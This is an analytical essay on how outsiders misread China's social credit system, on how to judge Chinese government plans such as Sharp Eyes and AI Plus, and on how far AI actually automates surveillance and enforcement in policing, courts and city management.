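# What the misreading of Chinese social credit teaches about judging AI-enabled authoritarian control

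## What did outsiders believe about Chinese social credit, and what existed?

China's social credit system is a loose set of government programmes made up of financial credit records, public blacklists of people and firms that broke a law or ignored a court, and campaigns for honesty. Its main blueprint is the State Council's *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)* (2014), in which China's cabinet told ministries and local governments what to build by 2020. Many people outside China came to believe instead that an AI system gave every Chinese citizen a single score for their whole conduct, and that this score determined who could travel, borrow money or get ahead. No such score existed. China did have a court blacklist that blocked millions of ticket purchases, points schemes in a few cities and, separately, police surveillance much harsher than anything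 in the social credit system. Researchers have since worked through the regulations and city records, so we can see fairly precisely where outsiders went wrong. This makes the episode a useful test case for people trying to forecast what AI will do for authoritarian governments.

### The popular picture

An early English-language account came from the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group. Its analyst Jay Stanley (2015), in *China's Nightmarish Citizen Scores Are a Warning For Americans*, described a score between 350 and 950 for everybody, linked to the national identity card. He wrote that two technology companies, Alibaba and Tencent, ran the system and that it would become mandatory by 2020. In his account, people would lose points for posting political opinions without permission, buying video games, or having friends who posted the wrong things, while a score of 700 made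 it easier to get a permit to visit Singapore. Stanley called the system "the ultimate tool of social control". Three days later he added a note saying that others had questioned his source. He wished he had given a clearer warning, considering the language barrier and how few journalists with direct knowledge of China had covered the subject.

In October 2018, Vice President Mike Pence told a Washington audience that China's rulers aimed to have by 2020 "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life", which he called the "Social Credit Score" (Pence, 2018, *On the Administration's Policy toward China*).

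Vincent Brussee writes in *China's social credit score* that some commentators seemed to imagine an algorithm that used nationwide AI cameras and internet surveillance to fix everyone's place in society. Brussee, then an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a German research institute, collected lines from European parliamentary debates and online commentary. According to one of them, a citizen whose score dropped to 950 would face re-education, though 950 was the best possible score on the ACLU's scale. Few people seem to have noticed that the details did not fit together, and CHRGJ (2021), a human rights centre at New York University, found the image entrenched in the West, both in the media and in some academic debate.

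### The three parts of the system

Jeremy Daum, a researcher at Yale Law School, has translated many of the social credit regulations. In *Untrustworthy*, he divides social credit into financial credit reporting, blacklists with joint penalties, and moral education. He argues that the three have different goals, methods and even terminology, and that it makes little sense to discuss them as one thing.

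Financial credit reporting is the oldest and most familiar part. Banks had no records on a large share of the population (Daum had heard estimates of two thirds), and so had no basis for lending to them. The People's Bank of China, the central bank, compiles a report on each borrower's debts and obligations, which lenders can consult. Jamie Horsley, in *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real*, points out that the standard report contains no score, although the bank's credit centre offers financial credit scores as a separate product. Those scores resemble the ones American lenders use.

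The blacklists address a different problem. A company that sold unsafe food could pay its fine, register again under a new name and carry on. Daum explained the remedy in a 2018 China Law & Policy interview, *What's the T on China's Social Credit System?* Every person and company gets a fixed identification number, so that a record follows its owner. Each agency decides which violations in its field are serious enough for its blacklist, and sends the names to a shared website every month or so. Agencies also sign agreements to penalise one another's offenders, so a blacklisting for selling tainted food may count against a firm that applies to run a securities business.

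A name is either on a blacklist or off it, and Rogier Creemers (2018), in *China's 'Social Credit System' Isn't What It Sometimes Seems*, found no numerical scoring behind the central lists. Daum did not find that the lists created new duties, since they collect violations of existing laws. They do add further punishment on top of the original fine, and Chinese lawyers dispute whether the agencies have the legal power to impose it.

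Moral education is the vaguest part. In its 2014 plan, the State Council called for a "Sincerity Activity Week", a "Credit Record Care Day" on 14 June, and model citizens for others to learn from. The local schemes that gave residents points for volunteering or deducted points for offences mostly belong to this part. Daum regards them as publicity for honesty with small prizes. From 2019, the central authorities ruled out using the scores to penalise people.

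### The court blacklist

Most of the stories about people who could not board a plane involve one list, which is kept by the courts. Chinese courts have long had trouble making losing parties pay. In 2013 the Supreme People's Court began to publish the names of people and company representatives who defy judgments, and it enlisted banks and transport authorities to restrict what they can buy, according to *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (Cao, 2026), a report in the state-run *China Daily*. People on the list cannot buy air tickets, high-speed rail tickets or luxury goods, because a debtor with money for such things is expected to pay the creditor first. The aviation authority's own rules can also ban a passenger from flying for attacking staff at the boarding gate, but Daum considers bans on flights and other expensive purchases essentially unique to the courts' list.

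Chinese courts do not need a score or a prediction to list dishonest judgment debtors, publish their details or remove them from the list. China Justice Observer's *7 Tips on the List of Dishonest Judgment Debtors in Chinese Courts* (2018) gives six grounds for listing, including refusing to pay despite having the means, hiding property, and resisting enforcement with forged evidence or threats. The court publishes the debtor's name, age and gender, along with what they owe and how they evaded payment. Someone who can pay and refuses stays on the list until the debt is settled, the creditor asks for removal and the court agrees, or one of a few other conditions applies. The usual term for the other grounds is two years. People who cannot pay should not be listed.

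The scale is large, but the best-known figures count instances rather than people. By March 2018 courts had made 9.961 million listings and blocked 10.148 million purchases of air tickets and 3.912 million of fast-train tickets, according to China Justice Observer's *How Does China's System of Dishonest Judgment Debtors Operate?* (2019). A debtor who tried ten times to buy a ticket appears ten times in these figures. New listings have since started to fall, but there were still 1.033 million in the first half of 2025, according to court data in GMT8 Press' *Supreme Court* (2025).

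Some of the consequences are hard to defend. In July 2018 a court in the city of Hengshui proposed that seven private schools turn away the children of listed debtors and remove those already enrolled. Someone who owed about 600 yuan, less than a hundred dollars, could end up on the same list as a firm that had defaulted on a billion. Banks sometimes kept a debtor's record after the court had deleted the name from the list. Enforcement was also incomplete. Cao describes a debtor surnamed Gu who bought air and rail tickets despite the restrictions and took 25 trips abroad before he was stopped, which suggests that the state's surveillance was limited.

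### Mostly companies, mostly paperwork

The fullest description of the system in practice is MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, which draws on more than a thousand official documents and on data from 28 cities that Beijing had chosen as models. The system mainly targeted companies. It covered individuals chiefly as debtors or as the people legally responsible for companies that had broken the rules. The model cities' blacklists held just over 700,000 people and firms, equal to about 0.5 per cent of the population, and 70 to 90 per cent of the listings were for people who had defied court judgments. By Horsley's account, an adult who has never run a business, borrowed money, broken the law or defaulted on a judgment is unlikely to appear in the database.

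MERICS also judged social credit the least digitised of China's monitoring programmes. Officials relied on human reports, Excel sheets and the messaging app WeChat. For various industry blacklists, only 10 to 25 per cent of the records reached the central databases. Vincent Brussee adds in *China's social credit system is actually quite boring* that one of the almost 400 departments supposedly supplying data in the city of Anqing made 90 per cent of the uploads. The model cities together claimed more than 70 pieces of data per resident, but MERICS could find only one or two per resident that had anything to do with credit. Since these were the showcase cities, the rest of the country was probably further behind.

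The system was clumsy, but it could still do harm, and officials used it for political purposes. Authorities in Anqing blacklisted a resident for "causing panic" with a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected COVID-19 patient. In Inner Mongolia, officials threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of school to protest compulsory teaching in Mandarin. Blacklists enforce whatever is in the law, and Chinese law includes a good deal of censorship. Dev Lewis, writing for the British innovation foundation Nesta, suggests that the laws may be a bigger problem than the system that enforces them. The popular picture was partly right about punishment for speech but wrong about how it happened, which was by an official deciding to put someone on a blacklist.

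### How the facts became a citizen score

Outsiders formed the false picture from these facts by making four mistakes. They mistook a plan for a working system, a local pilot for a national one, a private product for a state programme, and clerical work for AI.

The plan was the 2014 outline, and many journalists read its end date as the day one integrated system would start. Some of its aims were alarming. The State Council wanted officials to evaluate internet users' online behaviour and "record their credit rank". But that was an instruction to build something, and it concerned online conduct, not a person's whole life. Daum found no social credit score in the outline or in any other high-level document. Brussee qualifies this slightly, noting that the State Council spoke in late 2016 of exploring scores for "personal integrity".

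The local pilots were real, and one closely resembles the popular picture. SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a Stanford University brief on research by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas, describes a city of one million that scores every adult by 389 rules and puts those with the lowest grade under police monitoring. Only 19 of China's roughly 330 cities ran a broadly similar scheme, and the researchers chose this one because it tracked the widest range of behaviour.

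Sesame Credit is a private, voluntary scoring and loyalty scheme from Alibaba's financial affiliate. Stanley's post describes Alibaba as in charge and shopping as a factor in the score, details that fit a commercial scheme like this far better than anything the government ran. Creemers notes that a low Sesame score brought no sanctions and that the central bank refused the company a credit-scoring licence. Sesame did have a link to the state, but in the documented case the data flowed from the state to the company. In 2016 the high court of Zhejiang province agreed to give Sesame its list of debtors.

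Creemers found no AI in the government's decisions in 2018. The automatic function he could document only counted how many times a name appeared on the warning lists that departments sent in, and flagged any name that appeared three times or more.

### Why such systems are hard to judge from outside

Secrecy partly explains the misreading, though less for social credit than for other programmes. The police systems used to watch dissidents, or the Uyghurs in Xinjiang, are far more covert. Most social credit rules are public, but they are spread across thousands of documents on ministry, provincial and city websites, with no central collection. MERICS doubts that even the national government can easily survey them all. Asia Society's *'The Confusion is a Feature, not a Bug!'* suggests that some of the vagueness may be intentional. Citizens who cannot tell how far a system reaches have a reason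 to be careful everywhere.

Language made the misunderstanding worse. The Chinese term for credit reporting often appears in English as "credit scoring", according to Horsley, although the original term doesn't refer to a score. Daum told China Law & Policy that some reporters had mistaken the courts' list for a general blacklist of people whose credit had fallen below a certain level. Readers who didn't know Chinese had little chance of catching either error.

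China lacks independent courts and a free press, as Daum stresses. Lawsuits and investigative reporting would otherwise have exposed much of this, including the abuses. Outsiders had to rely on official announcements, company publicity and a few reports by visitors. People inside the country were not much better informed. In a survey by a *China Youth Daily* research centre, 83.9 per cent of respondents said they feared being on a blacklist without knowing it.

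## How should a government's plan be read?

The State Council's 2014 outline, one of the official announcements that outsiders relied on, was a poor description of the China of 2020. But parts of it did come about, and a reader who ignored it would have missed them. To tell those parts from the rest, we need to know what kind of document a planning outline is, who has to act on it, and what evidence should appear later if they do.

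### Who has to obey which text

China's national legislature passes laws, the State Council issues administrative regulations, and local people's congresses pass local regulations. These laws and regulations can impose duties on citizens and set penalties. But much of what foreign readers come across is policy documents, which mainly direct officials. A planning outline sets goals for a period of years. "Opinions" are instructions from a higher office to lower ones about how to pursue a task. "Measures" are the working rules of a particular programme, such as a city's points scheme.

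The State Council's 2014 outline told every locality and department to set up a working group, write its own implementation plan and evaluate its progress regularly. Governments at every level had to cover their share of the costs in their own budgets. The outline promised commendations for outstanding results and threatened to hold officials to account if they did not push the work forward. A mayor therefore had to do something about social credit and be able to show it, but had a lot of freedom in deciding what to do.

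In practice the line between policy and law is blurry. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency that helps to coordinate social credit, set out the permitted penalties for untrustworthy conduct in a national list, the *全国失信惩戒措施基础清单（2021年版）* (2021). Agencies may go beyond the list only if a law, a regulation or a central policy document provides for it. The NDRC gives the 2014 outline as a basis for at least four blacklists, including one for serious misconduct online, which covers spreading rumours. Dismissing the outline as rhetoric would have been a mistake on this point, because seven years later officials could still cite it as their authority for blacklisting someone over a post.

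### What the verbs commit anyone to

"Explore" is the weakest of the common verbs in a government plan. It lets local governments try something without requiring them to. "Establish" is an instruction to create something, but without a date or a responsible agency the work can stay unfinished for years. Adverbs weaken the commitment further. The State Council's outline called for a credit reporting system covering the whole of society to be "basically" complete by 2020, which let officials declare success while much remained unfinished. A firm commitment has a number, a deadline and a named agency responsible for the result. The outline has few of these. It calls for credit records on every person in the country but gives no figure for how much each record should contain.

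Translation can change the strength of a commitment or lose it altogether. In the English version of the outline, the State Council wants officials to record the "credit ranking" of lawyers, teachers, journalists, tour guides and other professionals, but the Chinese text mentions only credit records for them. In one sentence of the Chinese text of *Guiding Opinions Concerning Strengthening the Construction of a Personal Sincerity System* (2016), China's State Council General Office tells officials to explore a system of integrity points, but the English version leaves out the points. A reader relying only on the translations would find a ranking that the State Council had not ordered and miss the one sentence about scoring people. The Stanford project that hosts both translations warns that it has not double-checked them.

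It also helps to read several texts in the order they were published. China's State Council General Office had already set the aim of "accelerating" social credit in *Some Opinions Concerning the Construction of a Social Credit System* (2007). A government that announces much the same goal again seven years later probably has not reached it. But a short phrase can also become a full plan. Minxin Pei, in China Leadership Monitor, traces the 2014 outline to a single line, little noticed at the time, in a 2013 Communist Party decision. It therefore matters whether later texts add deadlines, agencies and quotas or just repeat the earlier wording.

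### Why Beijing leaves so much open

Some of the vagueness is deliberate. Sebastian Heilmann's *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise* (2008) describes how the central government lets localities try out policies and then turns the ones it likes into national rules. If a pilot goes badly, Beijing can blame the city. The drawback is that dozens of places do different things under one name.

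Local officials also choose which orders to take seriously. Kevin O'Brien and Lianjiang Li (1999), in *Selective Policy Implementation in Rural China*, found that rural officials enforced unpopular orders that their superiors could measure, such as birth quotas and tax collection, while neglecting popular ones that were harder to measure. Digital projects have a similar problem. According to Brussee, in *China's digital paradox*, performance reviews reward local officials for making results look good, which gives them reason to inflate their data. Many departments lack the money and skilled staff for ambitious systems. Some would also rather not have them, because local governments have long benefited from knowing things that Beijing does not, and a shared database takes that advantage away.

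Social credit had all of these troubles, and nobody had settled what it was for. In The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?*, Brussee blames vague ambitions, too little funding and infighting between institutions. He recounts that when researchers asked local officials in 2019 what the social credit system was to them, the officials said they couldn't figure it out and asked whether the researchers could tell them. Dozens of agencies brought their own interests to the project, and they could not have connected their systems even if they had wanted to, because they lacked common standards for collecting and formatting data.

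Brussee suggests that three things determine how fast Chinese authorities adopt a digital system: urgency, scope and scale. Urgency speeds adoption, especially when leaders see a threat to the regime, because funding becomes available and officials comply. Adoption is slower when a system has to track many different things (scope) or needs many regions and departments to cooperate (scale). Scope and scale both worked against social credit, while all three factors favor a police system built for one region and one purpose. These are one analyst's rules of thumb, but we can test them on other plans.

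### The stages from plan to effect

A plan is only the beginning of a sequence, and each later stage needs evidence of its own.

| Stage | What would show that a system has reached it |
|---|---|
| Announced | A published plan or speech with the system's name and purpose |
| Ordered | A task for a named agency, with a deadline, quota or technical standard |
| Funded | A budget line or a transfer of money from a higher level of government |
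| Bought | A contract award with a supplier and a price |
| Installed | Inspection reports, maintenance contracts, or visitors who have seen the equipment |
| Connected | One agency's data turning up in another agency's system |
| Used | Case files, court records or staff accounts of officials acting on the output |
| Having an effect | People losing or gaining something, or behaving differently from people in places without the system |

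Systems do not always go through the stages in this order. Some cities were scoring residents before the State Council published its outline, and police can buy and use a system that nobody ever announces. A system can also be in use in one city and only an idea in another, so anyone making a claim about it should name the place.

### Personal scores, stage by stage

At the national level, personal scores hardly got past the first stage. The outline did not include them, and when China's State Council General Office mentioned integrity points in 2016, it set no deadline, no scale and no penalties for a low total.

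Some cities went much further. Suining reportedly deducted points for petitioning the government and for online comments, and Rongcheng deducted them for littering or jaywalking. Suzhou planned penalties for missing reservations or cheating in online games, and Wenzhou made ambitious plans in 2014. Brussee notes that many such schemes never materialised, so a list of cities with scoring includes both working programmes and ones that were only announced. At least one scheme reached the final stage, in the city where the lowest grade brought police monitoring.

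In 9DASHLINE's *In Conversation with Vincent Brussee* (2023), Brussee says few outsiders questioned the leap from these local schemes to a national score, because it matched what they already believed about Chinese surveillance. He adds that even some well-regarded China experts did not question it.

Inside China, the pilots met opposition. Legal scholars argued that "credit" should concern debts and compliance with the law, and had little to do with conduct such as eating on the subway. Official media criticised scoring schemes for unlawfully restricting people's rights. In July 2019 Lian Weiliang, a deputy head of the NDRC, told reporters that scores could be a basis for rewards but not for punishment. He said a low score could not limit anyone's access to basic public services or legal rights, according to BloombergQuint's *China Vows Bad Social Credit Scores Won’t Hurt People’s Rights*.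 He also admitted to "inappropriate punishment measures" in some regions, according to the South China Morning Post. The following month an NDRC spokesperson complained that some local rules had extended penalties to unsuitable kinds of conduct, according to Global Times' *China to improve, prevent abuse of social credit system* (2019).

The pandemic made the problem more urgent. Some cities threatened to blacklist people for not wearing masks or not getting tested, and lockdowns left some people unable to repay their loans. At the end of 2020 the central government restricted blacklisting to severe violations of the law and threatened to abolish pilots that did not comply. In December 2021 the NDRC limited penalties to 14 kinds and told agencies they could not justify new ones by saying the existing ones were too weak. A companion catalogue restricts what the state may record as credit information.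 NDRC's *全国公共信用信息基础目录（2025年版）* (2025) keeps that restriction, with 13 categories.

These limits also come from official texts, so we should trust them no more readily than the plans. There is some evidence that cities obeyed them. Wenzhou released a scheme in 2019 that offered only encouragement. Rongcheng changed its rules in 2021 so that residents had to apply to join and could only gain by joining, and German journalists who visited in 2024 found that nobody cared about collecting points any more. This is good evidence about Rongcheng but weaker evidence about other places. The rules also have exceptions, and local authorities may publish a supplementary list where a local regulation provides for additional penalties.

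The national project has lost momentum, though it is not quite dead. In late 2022 the NDRC published a draft social credit law that Brussee thought read as if the agency had asked every government body for its ideas and pasted the answers into one document. The draft then disappeared from public view for two years. According to The China Story, central authorities issued fewer new social credit documents in 2023 than in any year since 2014, but an action plan of June 2024 still included points as an incentive. The court blacklist has continued throughout, with about nine million people on it. Brussee argues that it has lasted because a single institution with a clear job runs it.

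### Sharp Eyes, a plan that officials mostly carried out

Sharp Eyes, a national programme of video surveillance, had a much more definite plan than social credit. In May 2015 the NDRC and eight other departments called for cameras to cover key public areas, including all roads, by 2020, and for authorities to share the footage, according to Xinhua's *China to fully cover key public areas with video surveillance by 2020* (2015). Local governments had to make sure that most of the cameras worked around the clock. Officials can measure progress by counting cameras, and the police wanted them. The target was still somewhat flexible, because covering 100 per cent of "key" public areas depends on which areas are classed as key.

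We can trace the 2015 order in local plans. *南京市公共安全视频监控建设联网共享技术导则* (2018), from Nanjing's video office, lists the 2015 document as its first standard and bases pages of technical rules for connecting and labelling cameras on it. A year earlier, Luhe District's video office (2017) had planned cameras for every bus stop and taxi in its part of the city. It wanted to film pedestrians at least once every 10 minutes of walking in the main urban area and once every 30 on the outskirts. In Shawan, a county in Xinjiang, consultants measured the existing 484 cameras against the 2015 policy, found them insufficient and proposed a network of 4,791. Only 70 of these were to have facial recognition, including 50 for mosques.

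The central government also distributed 3.1 billion renminbi for the programme between 2015 and 2017, according to *State of Surveillance*, a report by the online magazine ChinaFile, and it expected 250 model cities to put in 10 billion between 2016 and 2020. ChinaFile also analysed some 76,000 procurement notices, the published calls for bids and contract awards that show what agencies set out to buy. Notices that mentioned Sharp Eyes led to more than 14 billion renminbi (about $2.1 billion) of spending between 2016 and 2020. In 2019, at least 998 counties, a third of the national total, bought surveillance equipment.

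Officials ordered, funded and bought Sharp Eyes on a very large scale. There is less evidence of what they installed and how well they used it. ChinaFile warns that purchases do not reliably predict either, and its data stop in May 2020, before the deadline. I would be surprised if most of the cameras were never installed, but I know of no independent count showing that the programme reached 100 per cent.

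Connecting the cameras went more slowly. In 2020 no single database held all the country's surveillance data, and even the most sophisticated tracking systems could lose someone who crossed a county line. Local governments had bought their systems separately, and many were looking for software to link them, as some still are. Changning is a rich district of Shanghai, one of China's most advanced cities, yet in 2026, six years after the deadline, its police sought bids for equipment to bring in video from cameras outside the police network and to share 512 video streams with the district's Sharp Eyes platform (Shanghai Public Security Bureau, Changning branch, *上海市公安局长宁分局新一代视频联网设备配套升级改造公开招标项目 招标需求文件*).

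Brussee's three factors explain this result fairly well. A county can put up cameras by itself, but sharing the footage takes agreement between many offices, so installation moved faster than sharing. The gaps in sharing should not reassure people too much, because cameras that cannot follow someone across the country can still catch them outside the local mosque.

### The AI Plus plan

In August 2025 the State Council issued its *Opinions on Deeply Implementing the "AI Plus" Initiative*, a plan to spread AI through six areas, including science, industry, consumer goods and public governance. It sets a target for the adoption rate of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

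These are opinions, so they direct officials and create no new duties for citizens. The targets look firmer than most of the 2014 outline because they have numbers and dates, but it is unclear what the 70 per cent measures. It could be people, companies or government offices, and someone who opens a chatbot once a month might count as a user. Local officials will have to report progress, which gives them good reason to choose a generous definition. China could therefore reach the target without much change in how the state treats people, or miss it even as one ministry builds a formidable system.

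By Brussee's factors, AI Plus as a whole looks more like social credit than like Sharp Eyes, because its scope is enormous and it needs nearly every department and region to take part. I expect wide but uneven adoption, a lot of relabelling of existing projects, and weak links between agencies. Progress will probably be faster where a single agency has money and a narrow task. The State Council also asks for more AI in public safety warnings and in maintaining public order, and police forces have both the money and a narrow task. For readers worried about repression, policing is the first place to look, and the next thing to check is whether the Ministry of Public Security follows up with technical standards, budgets and contracts.

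This forecast could be too cautious. Mismatched data formats held social credit back for years, and current AI models read messy records much better than the software of 2014 did, though they help less when officials don't want to share their data.

### What a plan is good evidence of

A government's plan is good evidence of its intentions and priorities and fairly good evidence of its future spending, but it is very little evidence of what a system can do or what happens to the people in it. Someone who used the outline in 2014 only to forecast what Chinese officials would want and where they would spend money would have done quite well. They would have expected more blacklists, joint penalties across departments, identification codes for people and firms, local databases and a lot of publicity about honesty, and all of these followed in some form. They would have been wrong if they had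 also assumed that the databases would work together or that useful records would cover everyone.

A plan's omissions can also be informative, but only for some kinds of system. A compulsory national citizen score would need thousands of local offices to cooperate, so Beijing would have to send them instructions, some of which would almost certainly become public. The absence of such instructions was therefore decent evidence against the score. It would be much weaker evidence against a surveillance tool that one police department can buy and run alone.

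## How much of the work is done by machines?

Before camera footage can lead to a punishment, someone has to work out what it shows and decide what to do about it. In social credit, clerks and judges did most of the equivalent work. Software now does a larger share in other parts of the Chinese state, but it is hard to establish how much larger, because the companies that sell these systems and the officials who buy them both like to exaggerate how advanced they are.

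### From showing data to acting alone

Researchers who study automated decisions in government ask which parts of a job software does and which parts officials do. *Automated decision-making and good administration* (Roehl 2023) describes a range, from software that gathers information and shows it to an official, to software that also suggests a decision, to software that decides without any official taking part. *Automating Governance and Data-Driven Scoring in China* (Yu and Creemers) draws on a finer, six-level version of Roehl's scale. Chinese examples fit the six levels roughly as follows.

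| Level | Who does what | Example from China |
|---|---|---|
| No automation | Officials gather the facts and decide | A judge finds that a debtor has hidden property |
| Data acquisition and presentation | Software collects and displays information | Cameras on the Yangtze alert officers to illegal fishing |
| Suggested procedural steps | Software proposes what to do next | A court system in Shenzhen prompts judges to address doubtful points |
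| Supported decisions | Software recommends an outcome and an official decides | Software in Shanghai recommends sentences to prosecutors |
| Automated decisions | Software decides and no official takes part | WeChat blocks a private message |
| Autonomous decisions | Software also works out how to pursue a goal | Advertised for city management, with little public proof of use |

Most of social credit belongs near the top of the table. Officials entered the records and decided whom to blacklist, while software did little more than store, share and count the names. For this reason, Yu and Creemers call some of the system's functions "far less technological" than China's AI projects.

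Enforcement was more automated. A booking system could refuse to sell a listed debtor a ticket without anyone reviewing the case again, and it needed only a list and a matching identity number to do so.

An official's role can also be a formality if they may not refuse the system's recommendations. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police data system in Xinjiang, flags people for officers to investigate or detain. It combines automatically collected data with information that neighbourhood workers enter by hand, and officially it only supports decisions. But *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), notes that police had orders to follow the platform without question, even though early versions wrongly classed some people as high risk.

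During the COVID-19 pandemic, China's health code gave people a green, yellow or red status on their phones, which controlled their movement based on where they had been and whom they had been near. It was probably the closest China came to automated rule over a whole population. Yet *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) recounts that in 2022 local officials in Henan province reportedly decided to turn bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest.

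### The people behind the cameras

The political scientist Minxin Pei, in *The Sentinel State* (2024), argues that Chinese surveillance depends more on labour than on technology. He took his figures largely from yearbooks in which local governments and police forces report their own achievements. He told China Leadership Monitor that general-purpose informants probably make up 0.7 to 1.1 per cent of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people, most of them unpaid. The American radio station WBUR (2024) reported a single figure of 16 million. The police recruit other informants separately. Chinascope's summary of Pei's research gives 560,000 "special intelligence personnel" and between 830,000 and 1.2 million "eyes and ears", who report to neighbourhood officers.

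The professional force is small by comparison. China has about 2 million uniformed police. In an article for China Leadership Monitor, Pei estimates that it has 60,000 to 100,000 domestic secret police, or one for every 14,000 to 23,000 people. At East Germany's ratio of secret police to population, China would have about 8.5 million secret police.

Much of what informants report is mundane. Only about 3 per cent of the information is "enemy intelligence", such as what a dissident is up to, Pei told Cheung (2024) in *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*. The rest tells the authorities what is happening in society and where trouble might start. A police gazette from Shaanxi province describes the informants the police run directly. About a tenth of them infiltrated suspected gangs, dissident groups and underground churches. Another 40 per cent watched places such as railway stations,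 libraries and shopping malls, and the remaining half passed on whatever they happened to hear. The state also pays "grid attendants", who each patrol an area of roughly 1,000 people and report problems through a phone app.

Pei estimates that two national programmes keep close watch on 7.3 to 12.7 million people, slightly under 1 per cent of the population. The targets include repeat petitioners, former soldiers and followers of banned religious groups. Local officials and informants have to check where these people are, and the authorities may assign a team of five to one person around politically sensitive dates. Pei thinks the system could be overwhelmed if another 1 per cent of the population turned to protest.

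He considers China's system far more effective than East Germany's because of its technology, which lets police in Shanghai locate a traveller from Beijing as soon as the traveller's phone comes on. But he also told Cheung that people can defeat the technology relatively easily by wearing a mask or hat near cameras and wrapping their phones in aluminium foil. Events in 2022 are evidence against this second claim. After that year's protests against COVID-19 lockdowns, according to Ryan and colleagues, the authorities tracked down people who had covered their faces and had never dealt with the police, and warned them at home.

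Pei's sources also bias the comparison toward human labor. A county yearbook may record how many informants the police recruited, but not how police tracking software works. Pei acknowledges that outsiders know little about the high-tech side beyond the hardware that the state buys. His figures are good evidence that surveillance employs a great many people. They are much weaker evidence that cameras and phones contribute less than those people do, because one phone-tracking system may follow millions of people with very few staff.

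But machines also create work. Facial recognition cameras need constant cleaning because China is dusty, and local governments, which pay about 85 per cent of the cost of domestic security, are short of money to maintain them.

### Weber's reply

In *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (2025), Valentin Weber, a researcher at the German Council on Foreign Relations, thinks that AI is taking over this labour. He agrees with Pei that in the past the state's technology could collect information and, to some extent, analyse it, but people had to act on it. A camera could show who had visited an internet café, but a police officer had to go and knock on that person's door.

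Weber describes several ways the state is trying to fill the gap. Language models can help police search hundreds of thousands of cameras for someone in a green hoodie, and can suggest where to send patrols. Drones can follow protesters across a city. In March 2025, police in the Binjiang district of Hangzhou introduced a humanoid robot called Bin Xiaoxin, which works alongside drones, driverless vehicles and four-legged robots. Weber also sees a political motive, which is that China's leaders hope data straight from sensors will give them a more accurate picture than local officials' reports do.

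Weber moves quickly between what these machines do now and what they may do soon. He expects robots to start arresting dissidents, but reports that for now they may only identify suspicious behaviour and guide people. He also cites a maxim of the Chinese police, "digital assistants, not digital deciders", which would keep their systems at the level of supported decisions. A maxim is weak evidence of practice, as we can see from the orders to officers using the IJOP, but this one does show that the police have not publicly embraced machines that decide alone.

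Some of his claims about the present are too strong as well. He concludes from data-sharing projects around Beijing and Shanghai that the Party can monitor more than a fifth of the population "via a single pair of screens". The Changning police's search for video-sharing equipment in 2026 suggests that the Party could not yet do this even in Shanghai.

### Lenovo's city "super agent"

Weber's most striking example is an AI system for running cities that the computer maker Lenovo introduced in March 2025, with Wuyishan and Yichang as its first customers. A central "super agent" coordinates other AI agents specialising in areas such as transport and commerce. Weber says the system can carry out decisions, whereas earlier city-management platforms could only suggest them. If so, it would be at or near the highest level of automation.

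Weber then imagines what a police officer could do with such a system after a protest. The officer tells the super agent to prevent another one. The agent identifies everyone who took part, bars them from public transport for two days, restricts where their cars can go and messages their friends and relatives. It also assigns them community service and an hour a day with a chatbot that interrogates and indoctrinates them. Weber labels this scenario hypothetical and gives no evidence that either city has tried any of it.

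In the next paragraph, however, he returns to the two real cities and writes that the human role in managing them "is receding toward shallow participation". His source is an online article from 25 March 2025 announcing that Lenovo's smart city had come "to fruition". His source for the launch is a *China Daily* report of 20 March, with a headline that begins "Another Success!" Nobody could have seen in those few days how the work of city officials was changing, so the article could at most describe what Lenovo intended.

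Later coverage is more modest. A trade-press report by zhangxinyue (2025), published in May, called the projects in the two cities pilots and credited them with "early success", without an independent assessment. In late August, TMTPost's *Lenovo Bets Big on 'Super Intelligent Agents' as China Unveils Sweeping Ai+* described partnerships there and in two other places as under way. At an industry forum that October, a Lenovo manager named Huang Shan described obstacles to moving from a proof of concept to large-scale use, including messy data, pressure to show a return on investment and model upkeep. He added that a city agent with many functions might need a different hardware system for each one, which was unrealistic, according to Huanqiu's *联想首提“AI工厂* (2025). He was selling a solution to these problems, so he had no reason to play them down, but a company whose product already ran cities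 would probably not have presented them as unsolved.

The evidence is better for the systems Yichang was running before Lenovo arrived. Hubei Daily (2024) reported that over 100 AI devices along 232 kilometres of the Yangtze watched for illegal fishing and alerted enforcement officers. In Dangyang, a smaller city under Yichang's administration, a police drone flew to a minor collision, photographed the scene and directed the drivers on to the traffic police station, all in less than ten minutes. In June 2024, Yichang's city operations centre described its platform as a way to pool data on things like manhole covers, street lights and pipes, and to assist decisions. The centre gave itself a score of 96.5 points.

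The public record for Yichang therefore shows software that collects data, raises alarms and helps officials decide. Lenovo's agent may have done more since then, but the available accounts come from the company or coverage of its launches, and none documents the agent deciding and acting alone against a resident.

### Police, courts and prisons

Ryan and colleagues searched more widely, through police announcements, procurement documents, state media and official social media posts. They warn that government agencies and vendors have a motive to exaggerate what their systems can do, and that some of the claimed capabilities may be marketing or propaganda. They did not check each claim in detail. Their report is therefore most useful for showing where the state wants to use AI, though its evidence is firmer in a few places.

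In policing, the main example is the "City Brain" of Shanghai's Pudong district, which tracks 150 indicators, from emergency calls to rubbish disposal, and shares video with the police. In 2023 the town of Zhangjiang, within Pudong, sought a platform that would spot illegally parked vehicles, raise an alarm when crowds gathered and "intelligently enforce the law" against street vendors and similar offenders. This could mean the system issues fines by itself, but the Chinese sources don't make clear what happens in practice. Many police bureaus announced in 2025 that they had connected DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to their systems for tasks such as data analysis and dispatch. Ryan and colleagues think these uses of generative AI are at a fairly early stage.

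The evidence is stronger for prosecutors. Shanghai's "206 System", which the company iFlyTek developed and the city launched in 2019, reviews evidence, checks whether a suspect meets the conditions for arrest and assesses how dangerous the suspect is. Two academics with insider access examined data from 2018 to 2021 and found that decisions about arrest, bail and detention drew on more than 50 variables, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants the system's final recommendation but not how accurate the system was or how it had reached that recommendation.

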